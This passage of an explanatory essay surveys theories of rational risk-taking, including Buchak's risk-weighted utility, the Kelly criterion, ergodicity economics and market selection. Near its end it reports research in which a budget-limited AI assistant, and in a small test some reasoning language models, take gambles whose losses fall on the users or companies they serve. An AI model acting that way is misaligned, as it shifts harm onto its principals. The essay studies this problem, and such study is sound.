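Wilkinson lists other exceptions. Two options with the same expected value never become equally good to a risk-averse agent, however many times the choice is repeated. Some choices matter too much for later ones to balance out, such as Katharine McCormick's decision to fund the research that led to the contraceptive pill. And if people may not stick to a plan, they become cautious again near the end of life, when few other gambles remain. The exception for very large choices matters most for advice about the distant future.

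An agent who accepts evidential decision theory has less room for this exception. On that theory, agents should treat their own choice as evidence about what others who reason the same way will choose. If two other foundations reason exactly as this one does, its choice of B is evidence that they will choose B too. It should then compare three Bs with three As, even if it makes only one grant itself.

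### Uncertainty about everything else

Someone facing a single gamble still doesn't know how the rest of their life will go. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that this is a serious problem for Buchak, because her rule gives the right answer only when applied to final outcomes. Suppose a gamble gives equal chances of utility 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is 5/9. Grouping the lower two outcomes and replacing them with their own risk-weighted value lowers the gamble's value to 4/9. The same kind of grouping doesn't change a gamble's expected utility.

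A million dollars isn't a final outcome, since its owner may still fall ill or lose it. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize in the Allais choices with a bell curve around its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under r(p) = p², the supposedly sure million is then worth 0.887 and the gamble L2 is worth 0.900. The agent still prefers L4 to L3, and so takes the risk both times, as an expected-utility maximiser might. The model again predicts the common choices, the sure million and L4, if the standard deviation is 0.1 and the exponent in r is between about 2.05 and 2.9. But a person with that standard deviation would have to be certain, to more than 20 decimal places, that bad luck will not cancel out the million.

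Buchak replies that the curves should be skewed. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so its curve should have a long tail only on the low side, and the curve for no prize should have one on the high side. With these curves and a lower utility for $5M, she recovers the common answers at a scale parameter of 0.17. But skewing a bell curve also narrows it, so the actual standard deviation is about 0.106, close to the 0.1 that she accepts is too small.

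She also replies that people who answer the Allais questions treat the prizes as final outcomes, as one does in a thought experiment, and that her rule captures their reasoning. This seems right as an account of their thinking, but it is less helpful to someone making a real decision, where the rest of life is uncertain. Thoma and Weisberg note that Buchak herself expects risk-weighted and expected-utility agents to choose in much the same way once everything is taken into account.

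Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that Buchak's agents always prefer a stochastically dominant option, whichever of her risk functions they have, because those functions always rise with probability. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, a 50% chance of 200 dominates a 50% chance of 100.

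If nothing else is uncertain, Rabin's 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11 doesn't dominate refusing it. But suppose the agent's wealth at the end of the year is already uncertain by hundreds of dollars. For any target, the bet can help only if they would otherwise miss it by $11 or less, and can hurt only if they would otherwise clear it by less than $10. Outcomes in these two ranges are about equally likely, but the first range is slightly wider, so the bet improves the chance of reaching every target. The economists Strack and Tamuz show that anyone who respects dominance must accept the bet once this background uncertainty has a standard deviation above $200. The result requires the background uncertainty to be independent of the bet and to have exponential tails, meaning that extreme results become rarer at a steady rate. With a bell curve, the argument fails for very low targets.

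Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) applies this reasoning to the value of outcomes in general. Suppose the foundation cares about the total benefit in the world, and its uncertainty about the rest of that total is independent of the two projects, with exponential tails on both sides and a standard deviation of 1,500 units. B is then more likely than A to reach any given total, so every risk attitude that respects dominance favours B. Uncertainty about how many years of healthy life the next century will contain is far larger. But for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units to dominate a sure 100, the standard deviation would have to be about 140 billion. Background uncertainty can therefore make ordinary caution irrational without requiring people to accept every tiny chance of a vast benefit.

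A foundation could resist this conclusion about B in two ways. It could care about the difference it makes rather than the total, although Wilkinson's ancient Egypt example shows how hard that is to justify. It could also deny that B is independent of everything else. If a century-long project succeeds only in futures that are going well anyway, it does nothing for the worst ones, and a cautious foundation can still prefer A. The second objection seems stronger, because many long-range projects can succeed only if civilisation survives long enough.

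### What the permissive view rules out

Buchak's agents must have consistent probabilities and transitive preferences, and must never choose a dominated option. The risk function must rise continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. These limits allow a wide range of risk attitudes toward a gamble considered on its own. In this table, utility equals the amount at stake.

| Risk function | Value of a 50-50 chance of 0 or 100 | Value of project B | Gain needed to risk $100 on a coin toss |
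|---|---|---|---|
| √p | 71 | 1,581 | $41 |
| p | 50 | 500 | $100 |
| p² | 25 | 50 | $300 |
| p³ | 12.5 | 5 | $700 |

Any power of p above about 1.7 makes A better than B. Thoma and Weisberg think that even p² is extreme, because it means rejecting a coin toss to win $299 or lose $100, which few people would do. But that is a judgement about what is reasonable, and the formal limits allow both p² and p³.

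The limits do exclude maximin, the rule of judging every option by its worst outcome alone. Maximin ranks a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 200 as equal, because the worst outcome of each is 0, so it ignores a clear improvement. However, Easwaran shows that an agent can give infinite weight to the worst outcome and still respect dominance by also counting the other outcomes. Such an agent would take a guaranteed unit over a 99.9% chance of a million. Dominance permits this choice, but Buchak's requirement of finite weights rules it out.

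Other critics think Buchak permits too much. Someone whose risk function is r(p) = p² finds a sure 25 units exactly as good as a 50-50 chance of 0 or 100. If a fair coin decides which of the two they get, the prospect is worth only 18.75 to them, so they would give up as much as 6.25 units to avoid the toss. It is odd to give up anything to avoid a random choice between two options one likes equally. The betweenness condition rules this out, and Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that Buchak's theory is wrong to violate it. They also think expected utility theory rules out too many reasonable preferences.

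They favour weighted-linear utility, which multiplies each probability by a weight that depends on the outcome, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one. Suppose ending up with nothing has a weight of 11 and every other outcome a weight of 1. With the same utilities as before, L2 is worth 0.991 compared with 1 for the sure million, and L4 is worth 0.020 compared with 0.011 for L3, so the rule produces both common Allais answers. An agent who follows it is also indifferent between two equally good options and a coin toss between them. With these weights project B is again worth 50, so a foundation can choose A without violating betweenness.

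## The view that long-run growth fixes the right amount of risk

Expected utility theory and Buchak's rule both leave a foundation some freedom in how cautious to be. Some mathematicians, gamblers and investors think arithmetic removes this freedom for anyone who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings. They hold that the right amount of risk is the stake that makes such a person's wealth grow fastest in the long run. John Kelly published the formula for this stake in 1956, and gamblers call it the Kelly criterion.

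### The stake that grows fastest

Suppose a gambler wins each bet with probability p, and a win pays as much as a loss costs. The gambler stakes the same fraction f of current wealth every time, so a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets with k wins, a starting wealth of W₀ has become

W₀ × (1 + f)^k × (1 − f)^(n − k).

Over many bets the share of wins settles close to p, so the logarithm of wealth rises by an average of about

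g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is the expected log growth. It peaks where its slope is zero, which means p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Multiplying out gives p − pf = 1 − p + f − pf, and so f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly fraction. If p is one half or less, the gambler should stake nothing.

For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 20%. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with $25 and bets on heads 300 times. The median is the result with as many gamblers above it as below.

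| Stake on each bet | Long-run growth per bet | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.2% | $12 | $266 billion |
| 100% | total loss | $0 | $14 trillion trillion |

Every dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so staking everything on each bet maximises expected wealth, which grows to 1.2^n times the starting amount after n bets. But a gambler who does this has money left after ten bets only if all ten win, and the chance of that is 0.6%. The average is high because a gambler who wins all ten has 1,024 times the starting amount.

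At a 40% stake, a win followed by a loss leaves 1.4 × 0.6 = 84% of the original wealth, and the extra wins don't quite make up for this. Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%. Anyone who keeps staking more than that will almost surely end up with practically nothing, even though every bet is in their favour.

### What Breiman proved

The strongest results in favour of the Kelly fraction come from the mathematician Leo Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961). He compared staking this fraction with all other strategies, including those that vary the stake, over a long series of independent bets with the same favourable odds.

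Breiman showed that if a rival strategy's shortfalls from the best possible log growth add up without limit, then with probability one the ratio of the Kelly gambler's wealth to the rival's grows without limit. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) explains this for rivals who keep a fixed stake by noting that the logarithm of this ratio is a random walk that drifts upwards.

He also showed that, for a large enough goal, the Kelly gambler expects to need fewer bets than anyone whose strategy is essentially different. With the 60% coin, multiplying one's money by 1,000 takes about 340 bets at a 20% stake and about 460 at 10%. In his last theorem, Breiman worked out the best possible chance of reaching a target within a fixed number of coin tosses, and proved that the Kelly gambler's chance approaches it as the number of tosses grows.

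He concluded that the strategy was "by all reasonable standards" the best one as the number of bets grows without limit. This result guarantees nothing about any particular number of bets. After 300 tosses, a gambler who stakes 20% has about an 81% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10%, and it takes about 1,050 tosses for that chance to reach 95%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that the long run can be very long for risky business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, although a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low.

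*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019) recounts one short-run result, Bell and Cover's finding that the Kelly stake also solves a wide class of contests in which each of two investors tries only to finish ahead of the other. This matters to a fund manager whose clients compare rankings, but much less to a foundation, which gains nothing by beating other foundations. It may also bear on the separate question of which traders survive in a market.

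### Almost certainly ahead, and still worse off

Samuelson spent decades arguing against drawing advice from these theorems. He accepted the mathematics but denied that a strategy that almost surely ends up ahead must be the better one to choose.

Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) discusses a colleague who refused one coin toss but wanted a hundred. It shows that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single toss at every relevant level of wealth must also refuse the series. After 99 tosses, such a person would refuse the hundredth, so they would prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning they would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The condition about wealth is demanding, since many people would accept the toss if they were richer, and Samuelson warned against applying the theorem where it doesn't hold. Ross (1999) showed that accepting a long series of good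 bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common.

The same paper contains a more damaging argument, which concerns the rule "choose whichever option will more probably leave you better off". Suppose X is a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $1,000, Y is nothing at all, and Z is a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $1,000. The rule prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z does better than X unless X gains $1 and Z loses $1, which happens only 26% of the time, so the rule also prefers Z to X. Kelly's own criterion doesn't produce cycles like this, because it is the same as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. But the argument that one should follow it because it almost surely wins relies on the rule that produces the cycle.

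Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, applied the point directly to the Kelly strategy. He granted that the strategy makes it "virtually certain" that one will end up richer after a long series. But he showed that if utility is proportional to a power of wealth, positive or negative, the Kelly stake is wrong for every length of series and doesn't become a good approximation as the series gets longer.

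Samuelson described three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, in letters to the finance scholar William Ziemba. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is −1 divided by her wealth, which makes her the most cautious. The table applies their utilities to the 60% coin, assuming the $25 is all they have. The last two columns give each investor's certainty equivalent for 300 bets.

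| Investor | Best stake | Value of 300 bets at that stake | Value of 300 bets at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 38.5% | $3.2 million | $194,000 |
| Dick | 20% | $10,504 | $10,504 |
| Harriet | 10.1% | $526 | $25 |

Harriet would be just as happy not playing as betting the Kelly stake. For Tom, the Kelly stake wastes 94% of the game's value, and the loss grows with more bets. Yet Dick has about a 96% chance of finishing ahead of Tom, whose median result is only $34. Tom can know this and still prefer his own stake, because when he does finish ahead, he is far ahead. If 200 of the 300 tosses land heads, he has about $379 million and Dick has $35 million. Samuelson (1979), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, again begins by conceding that the Kelly investor will beat him "with odds that go to one".

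Kelly's defenders have mostly accepted this. The mathematician Edward Thorp (1975), who used the formula to size his blackjack bets, wrote that Kelly's and Breiman's results clearly distinguish logarithmic utility from other utilities as a guide to investing. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct but thinks they don't detract from the strategy's many practical uses. He also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz on when the Kelly stake is optimal. If a person's utility depends on final wealth and isn't logarithmic, the Kelly stake doesn't become optimal however long the game lasts. If it depends on the growth rate achieved, the Kelly stake does become optimal in the long run. So the theorems would settle how much risk to take for someone who cares about the growth rate for its own sake. That preference is unusual,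 since what people spend is money, and rationality doesn't require it.

### Betting less than the formula

Many professional gamblers and investors use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed share of the Kelly fraction. *Optimal Betting* (2025) defines it as any stake between zero and the Kelly fraction, and measures the risk by how widely the logarithm of wealth varies in the long run.

Betting less than full Kelly is popular because the growth curve is nearly flat at its peak. With the 60% coin, half Kelly means staking 10% of wealth on each toss, which gives three quarters of the maximum log growth with about half the volatility. If only 166 of the 300 tosses land heads, and about one gambler in 18 does that badly or worse, the $25 grows to $36 at full Kelly and $137 at half Kelly.

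Ziemba reports a simulation with a wider range of bets. Each gambler started with $1,000 and made 700 bets with an average profit of 14% of the amount staked. Over 1,000 runs, median final wealth was $17,269 with full Kelly and $8,043 with half Kelly. Gamblers ended with more than $100,000 in 166 of the full Kelly runs and only one of the half Kelly runs. But 130 of the full Kelly gamblers made no profit, compared with 46 at half Kelly, and the unluckiest full Kelly gambler was left with $18.

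The growth theorems don't determine which stake in this range to choose. Harriet's best stake of 10.1% is almost exactly half Kelly because choosing half Kelly is equivalent to having her utility function, exactly so for investments with lognormal returns and approximately so for other bets. Someone who chooses half Kelly has therefore revealed an ordinary taste for caution. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* uses another long-run criterion, choosing the stake with the highest ratio of average log growth to its standard deviation, which for the same 60% coin means not betting at all.

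Uncertainty about the odds is a reason to stake less than the Kelly formula recommends, whatever one's taste for risk. The formula needs the true probability, and a gambler who overestimates it stakes too much. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time but the gambler believes 60%, he stakes 20% and gets almost exactly zero growth, while the best stake is 10%. Ziemba gives the real example of the investor Mohnish Pabrai, who judged that shares in one company had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of becoming worthless. The Kelly formula recommends putting 97.5% of one's wealth into them, but Pabrai invested 10%. This was surely sensible, since nobody can know that the chance of losing everything is 1% and not 5%. Any adviser who has to guess the chances of a long-range project is in a worse position than Pabrai.

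### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters (2019) revived the view in a more ambitious form in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*. A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel copies of it equals the average that one copy goes through over time. Wealth that grows by multiplication isn't ergodic. Suppose a fair coin toss either raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average wealth of a large group of players rises by 5% a round, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. But one player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) describe a gamble in which utility likewise rises by 5% a round in expectation but falls by about 5% a round for any individual over time.

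Peters thinks that economists mistakenly used expected values where they needed time averages, then used psychology to explain the resulting puzzles. On his account, people maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time. When gains and losses multiply wealth, people behave as if they had logarithmic utility. When gains and losses only add or subtract fixed amounts, people behave as if they were risk neutral. A risk attitude would then reflect how someone's wealth changes rather than their character. As Peters puts it, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are". The idea is attractive because it would explain caution without a separate utility function for each person. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he adds that if utility functions are arbitrary, people can use them to justify reckless behaviour.

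Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time or across people. It applies to a choice that one person makes once, and Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage argued for it without mentioning repetition. They also give an example where maximising growth goes badly wrong. You have $10,000 and three rounds to play. In process A, each round divides your wealth by 1,000 for certain, so you end with a thousandth of a cent. In process B, each round multiplies your wealth by 10, except for a one in 10,000 chance that it shrinks by a factor of 10^200,000. B gives you a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the logarithm of B's rare collapse is so large and negative.

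Peters could answer that three rounds are not the long run, and that B would also ruin you if you played it for long enough. But people sometimes face choices with only a few rounds, and he recommends the growth rate as a general criterion. Doctor and colleagues add that people care about what they can spend along the way, for example while raising children, and that many outcomes have no growth rate. Peters's complaint about recklessness might apply to Tom, but Harriet's utility function makes her more careful than the growth rate requires, and it is hard to see what mistake she is making.

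The view predicts that a person's risk attitude should change with the way their wealth grows, which experimenters can test. Meder, Rabe, Morville and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, had people choose between gambles that added to their wealth in one condition and multiplied it in the other. Choices were close to linear utility in the adding condition and close to logarithmic utility in the multiplying condition, as Peters had predicted.

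Doctor and colleagues examined an early version of the study and doubt that it shows this. Participants started each condition with about $150 and made 312 choices, but the experimenters drew ten of these at random to determine the final payout, which they kept between zero and about $560. A participant who understood the rules should have cared only about the final payout, whereas the analysis treated every round as if it counted by itself. People are also bad at estimating the effects of repeated multiplication, so participants may have been more cautious in the condition that involved it because they found it confusing. This seems a serious alternative explanation, and an experiment that showed participants the distribution of final payouts would help to tell the two explanations apart.

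The economist Alexis Akira Toda, in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), interprets the theory as a recommendation to maximise the growth rate and objects that it has produced few testable implications. That objection is hard to reconcile with the experiment, whatever its flaws.

### What people do with a favourable coin

Choosing a stake different from Kelly's is not necessarily a mistake, but some ways of betting are bad by any standard. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, after telling them clearly that it landed heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics or finance or young professionals at finance firms. They could bet any part of their balance on heads or tails, had time for about 300 flips, and kept whatever they had at the end, up to $250. Players learned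 of this cap only when they placed a bet that would reach it if they won.

Simulated players who staked a constant 10%, 15% or 20% reached the limit 95% of the time, while 21% of the real players did. A third of the real players finished with less than they started with, and 28% went bust, which the experimenters defined as ending with under $2. The average payout was $91, compared with nearly $240 for steady betting.

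Some of this could reflect different attitudes to risk. Haghani and Dewey point out that the Kelly stake may not be optimal in their game, because of the limit and because $25 was hardly anyone's entire wealth. The average bet was 15% of the balance, which is reasonable, but players' stakes varied erratically, and 18 players bet everything on a single flip. 41 players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. No sensible attitude to risk justifies this, since the same stake on heads gives a better chance of the same prize. Players who often bet on tails were more likely to do so just after a run of heads, which suggests that they thought tails was due. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them also did poorly.

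An adviser could correct these players without knowing their preferences, by explaining that past flips don't affect the next one, or that staking 40% every time leads to losses in the long run. But the adviser would have no grounds for telling Harriet to double her stake.

### Decisions that come once

An adviser can be right or wrong about the growth rate of a given stake, the point at which growth turns negative and the chance of going bust. Aiming for the fastest growth is a choice to care about the typical result, whereas a risk-neutral gambler cares about the average and Harriet cares most about the bad results. But Breiman offers little help with project B, even to someone who makes that choice.

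Breiman's theorems require a long series of independent bets, with winnings that the gambler can stake again. A foundation's endowment roughly meets these conditions, since it earns returns every year and reinvests them. But Project B happens only once, and if it succeeds, the benefit is years of healthy life, which the foundation can't reinvest in the next project.

The foundation could still adopt logarithmic utility for its total benefit, but no fact about growth requires that choice. Logarithmic utility would also have odd effects. A foundation already sure of more than about 300 units of benefit from its other work should pick project B, and one with less should pick project A. A foundation with no other benefit should refuse B however large the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A Kelly gambler can always avoid this problem by holding some money back, but many one-off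 projects either work or produce nothing.

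## Whether markets and evolution select one risk attitude

Even if nobody can show that Dick's logarithmic utility is the right one, competition might eliminate everyone who bets differently. If competition left only one risk attitude, that might be a reason to call that attitude correct. In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that firms that don't maximise profits lose money and close, so the remaining firms behave like profit maximisers whatever their managers intended. Others made the same argument about investors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews this "market selection hypothesis" and concludes that it holds in some economies and fails in others.

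### Investors who follow fixed rules

Blume and Easley first studied the question in 1992, with investors who save a fixed share of their wealth and divide it among assets by a fixed rule. In the simplest market, one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $1 if it lands tails. The investors' bids set the prices.

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Tom, Dick and Harriet use the stakes they preferred at even odds. Dick's 20% stake amounts to putting 60% of his money on heads and 40% on tails, which matches the true chances. Tom puts 69% on heads and Harriet 55%. If all three save the same share and never change their proportions, the logarithm of the ratio of Dick's wealth to Tom's rises by an average of 0.019 a round, whatever the prices. For Dick and Harriet, the figure is 0.005. After 1,000 rounds Dick will typically have about 200 million times as much as Tom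 and 150 times as much as Harriet.

Blume and Easley proved a general version of this. An investor who saves as large a share as anyone, and divides it in proportion to the true chances, ends up with all the wealth. Someone with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility would invest this way, so the result seems to favor the Kelly fraction. If nobody follows this rule, however, the investors who prosper most aren't necessarily the best forecasters, as Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* For example, a man with logarithmic utility who wrongly thinks the chance of heads is 65% would outlast Tom, who knows it is 60% but bets a larger share of his wealth on heads.

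### Investors who plan ahead

It is strange for Tom to keep his fixed rule, since he liked a large stake because the odds were generous. Once heads tickets cost 60 cents and tails tickets 40 cents, the bet is no longer favourable, and any risk-averse person who knows the chances and has a steady income would rather hold equal numbers of both. Tom and Harriet would then invest in the same way.

Sandroni let investors choose how much to save and found that, among those who discount the future at the same rate, the ones who make accurate predictions prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy with complete markets, provided that total resources stay within fixed limits. Markets are complete when people can buy a claim that pays out on any possible event at any date. In such an economy, only patience and beliefs determine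 who survives.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index. For events that repeat independently with the same chances, an investor with discount factor β scores

s = ln β − Σ ρ_k ln(ρ_k / q_k),

where ρ_k is the true probability of outcome k and q_k is the investor's own estimate. The sum, called relative entropy, is zero for someone with true beliefs and grows as the beliefs get worse. Anyone who scores lower than another investor almost surely vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

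The way investors trade makes their long-run survival independent of their risk aversion. Each gives up consumption at dates they care little about, or in events they think unlikely, in return for consumption elsewhere. They trade until the value of an extra dollar to each investor, weighted by that investor's discount factor and probabilities, keeps the same ratio to everyone else's at every date and in every event. Over time, the low scorer's weights fall relative to the high scorer's, so an extra dollar must become ever more valuable to the low scorer by comparison. Since total consumption is limited, that can happen only if the low scorer's consumption shrinks towards nothing. Risk aversion affects only how quickly it shrinks.

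The table applies the index to an event with a true chance of 50%.

| Investor | Discount factor | Estimated chance | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 50% | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| Patient but wrong | 0.97 | 60% | −0.0305 | 0.0204 | −0.0509 |
| Patient and more wrong | 0.97 | 61% | −0.0305 | 0.0248 | −0.0553 |

The second investor outlasts the first despite being wrong about the chances. If only these two trade, the price of a ticket on the event settles at 60 cents, although the ticket pays out half the time. The third investor vanishes because his error is one percentage point larger.

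These results can take a very long time to appear. If the first two investors have logarithmic utility and start with equal wealth, the patient one needs about 620,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead. If they were equally patient, the accurate investor would need only about 270 rounds.

Blume and Easley show that when everyone has logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, wealth moves between investors exactly as probability moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule. Suppose two investors have equal wealth, and one gives an event a 60% chance and the other 50%. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens then costs 55 cents. If it happens, the first investor's share of the wealth rises to 54.5%, the same probability Bayes' rule would give that investor's hypothesis if both hypotheses started out equally likely. Among investors who start uncertain and learn the truth, those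 with more open-minded priors have more unknown quantities to estimate, so they learn more slowly and their share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. Each extra unknown divides their wealth, relative to the others', by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

### Where the result fails

When markets are incomplete, as they often are, accurate investors can lose to inaccurate ones. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two investors with square-root utility can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other thinks it will triple. People with this utility function save more when they expect higher returns, so the optimist saves three eighths of his wealth each period and the realist saves a quarter. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the realist has 2.5% of their combined wealth. If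 the market had also offered a ticket that paid out only if the asset doubled, the realist could have bet against the optimist.

The shape of the utility function matters here too, because an optimist with Harriet's utility would save less than a realist at the same returns and fall behind. Sandroni also found that people with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs keep an advantage when markets are incomplete, so Dick's position is more robust than Tom's or Harriet's. Incomplete markets are surely normal for long-range decisions, since nobody sells a ticket that pays if project B succeeds in 100 years.

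Economic growth also changes the result. The usual measure of curvature is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person, 0.5 for Tom, 1 for Dick and 2 for Harriet. In a steadily growing economy, the survival index also includes the growth rate multiplied by one minus this coefficient. Growth of 2% raises Tom's index by 0.01, leaves Dick's unchanged and lowers Harriet's by 0.02. If they are equally patient and accurate, Tom ends up with nearly everything, but in a shrinking economy Harriet would. Blume and Easley point out that this has little to do with risk, because it would happen even if the future were certain. The coefficient also measures how willing people are to move consumption from one date to another.

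### Offspring instead of money

In biology, the types with the most descendants become common. Robson's *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility* (1996) shows that the risk attitude evolution favours depends on whether individuals face risks separately or together. *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019) restates a version in which each individual draws a number of offspring and then dies.

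Suppose a gamble gives an equal chance of one offspring or three, and a safe way of life gives 1.8 on average. If each gambler's luck is independent, about half of them have three offspring in every generation, and their numbers double. If a drought hits all of them at once or not at all, their numbers triple in a good generation and stay the same in a bad one, so they triple every two generations. The table assumes equal numbers of good and bad generations.

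| Behaviour | Growth per generation | Descendants of one founder after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| All gamble, independent luck | 2.00 | 1,050,000 |
| All play safe | 1.80 | 127,000 |
| All gamble, shared luck | 1.73 | 59,000 |
| 37.5% take the shared gamble, the rest play safe | 1.84 | 192,000 |

Natural selection therefore favours types that maximise expected offspring when risks are independent, and types that maximise the expected logarithm of offspring when everyone shares the risk. It favours neither attitude in general. The same arithmetic applies when many copies of one AI system take the same gamble.

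Robson found that evolution may even favour types that choose a gamble worse for the individual. If each individual has an independent 49% chance of three offspring and otherwise has one, the type grows by a factor of 1.98 per generation. Types that prefer this gamble to the shared 50% chance would spread, although the shared gamble gives each individual better odds. They would be choosing a stochastically dominated option, which both expected utility theory and Buchak's rule forbid.

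The last row of the table shows that a mixed population can do better than a uniform one. Heller and Nehama trace the basic result to Lewontin and Cohen in 1969. In *Evolutionary foundation for heterogeneity in risk aversion* (2023), they show that a population grows at close to the highest possible rate if its members' coefficients of relative risk aversion are spread evenly between zero and two, a range that includes Tom, Dick and Harriet. If the model is right, evolution should have left people with different risk attitudes.

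How much caution shared risks favour is still unsettled. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, distinguish changes in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly kill part of a population. In their continuous-time model, evolution favours a type that treats shared changes in these rates just like independent risks and takes a different attitude only to disasters.

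### Agents that stop when the money runs out

Traders in these models disappear gradually, but many real agents must stop as soon as their resources run out. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows how this constraint changes the behaviour of an agent that only maximises its expected total reward. An agent with a budget of 10 can lose at most 10, because the process then ends and someone else bears any further loss.

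Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget reaches zero, the user leaves. The last column shows what each reply is worth to the assistant if it has 10 points and one round left.

| Reply | Possible results | Expected value | Value to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
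| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant picks the extremely detailed answer, which is worse than the moderate one for anyone who bears the full loss. With the same 10 points but many rounds left, it asks for more detail, because losing the user would forfeit all later rewards. With a large budget, it gives the moderate answer. The assistant has the same goal in all three cases, though an observer might infer three different risk attitudes.

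The user or company that the assistant works for (its principal) may suffer the whole loss of 100. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the assistant still can't lose more than 10. The principal can instead raise the reward for a neutral result from 1 to above 9, so that the assistant asks for more detail. This works only because asking has no possible result in common with the extreme answer, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that such an alternative often won't exist. A second conflict arises when the principal cares about a longer period than the agent plans for. Extending the agent's horizon can help, although in one of their simulations the agent gave up the risky action only when the horizon grew from 100 rounds to 200.

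Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a small test on language models. Each model had $1 and a choice between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a golden coin that won or lost $10 with equal chances. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds to play, choosing the golden coin first gives the higher expected total, $6.88 against $6.50 for silver. The reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when told to take their time, but silver when told to answer quickly. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, every model correctly chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the test as qualitative, and all the models are now well out of date. But it suggests that more careful reasoning can make an agent take risks its principal would not want, if the agent's instructions leave out the losses that fall on others.

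Judging agents by how long they last would not solve this problem either. An assistant that only asked for more detail would never lose a user, but it would earn one point a round when it could have averaged seven.

### Whether survivors are right

The accurate investor with a discount factor of 0.95 vanishes even though he makes no mistake. He knows the true chances and prefers to consume early, so he sells his later consumption to a more patient investor, who outlasts him despite holding a false belief. In a complete market this outcome is Pareto optimal, which means nobody could be better off, by their own beliefs and preferences, without making someone else worse off.

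Something similar can happen to firms. The economists Dutta and Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm pays out so much that a run of losses will almost surely bankrupt it eventually. Firms that hold back more money may last forever, so after a long time nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise expected dividends, but this gives an owner who wants the dividends no reason to prefer those firms.

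Survival also depends on who else is competing. Alchian compared it to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* adds that when only the most accurate investor survives, the market loses the accuracy that comes from averaging opposite errors. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two equally patient investors put it at 60% and 35%. The first outlasts the second, so the price of a contract paying $1 if the event happens moves to 60 cents, although the average of their estimates, 47.5%, was much closer to 50%.

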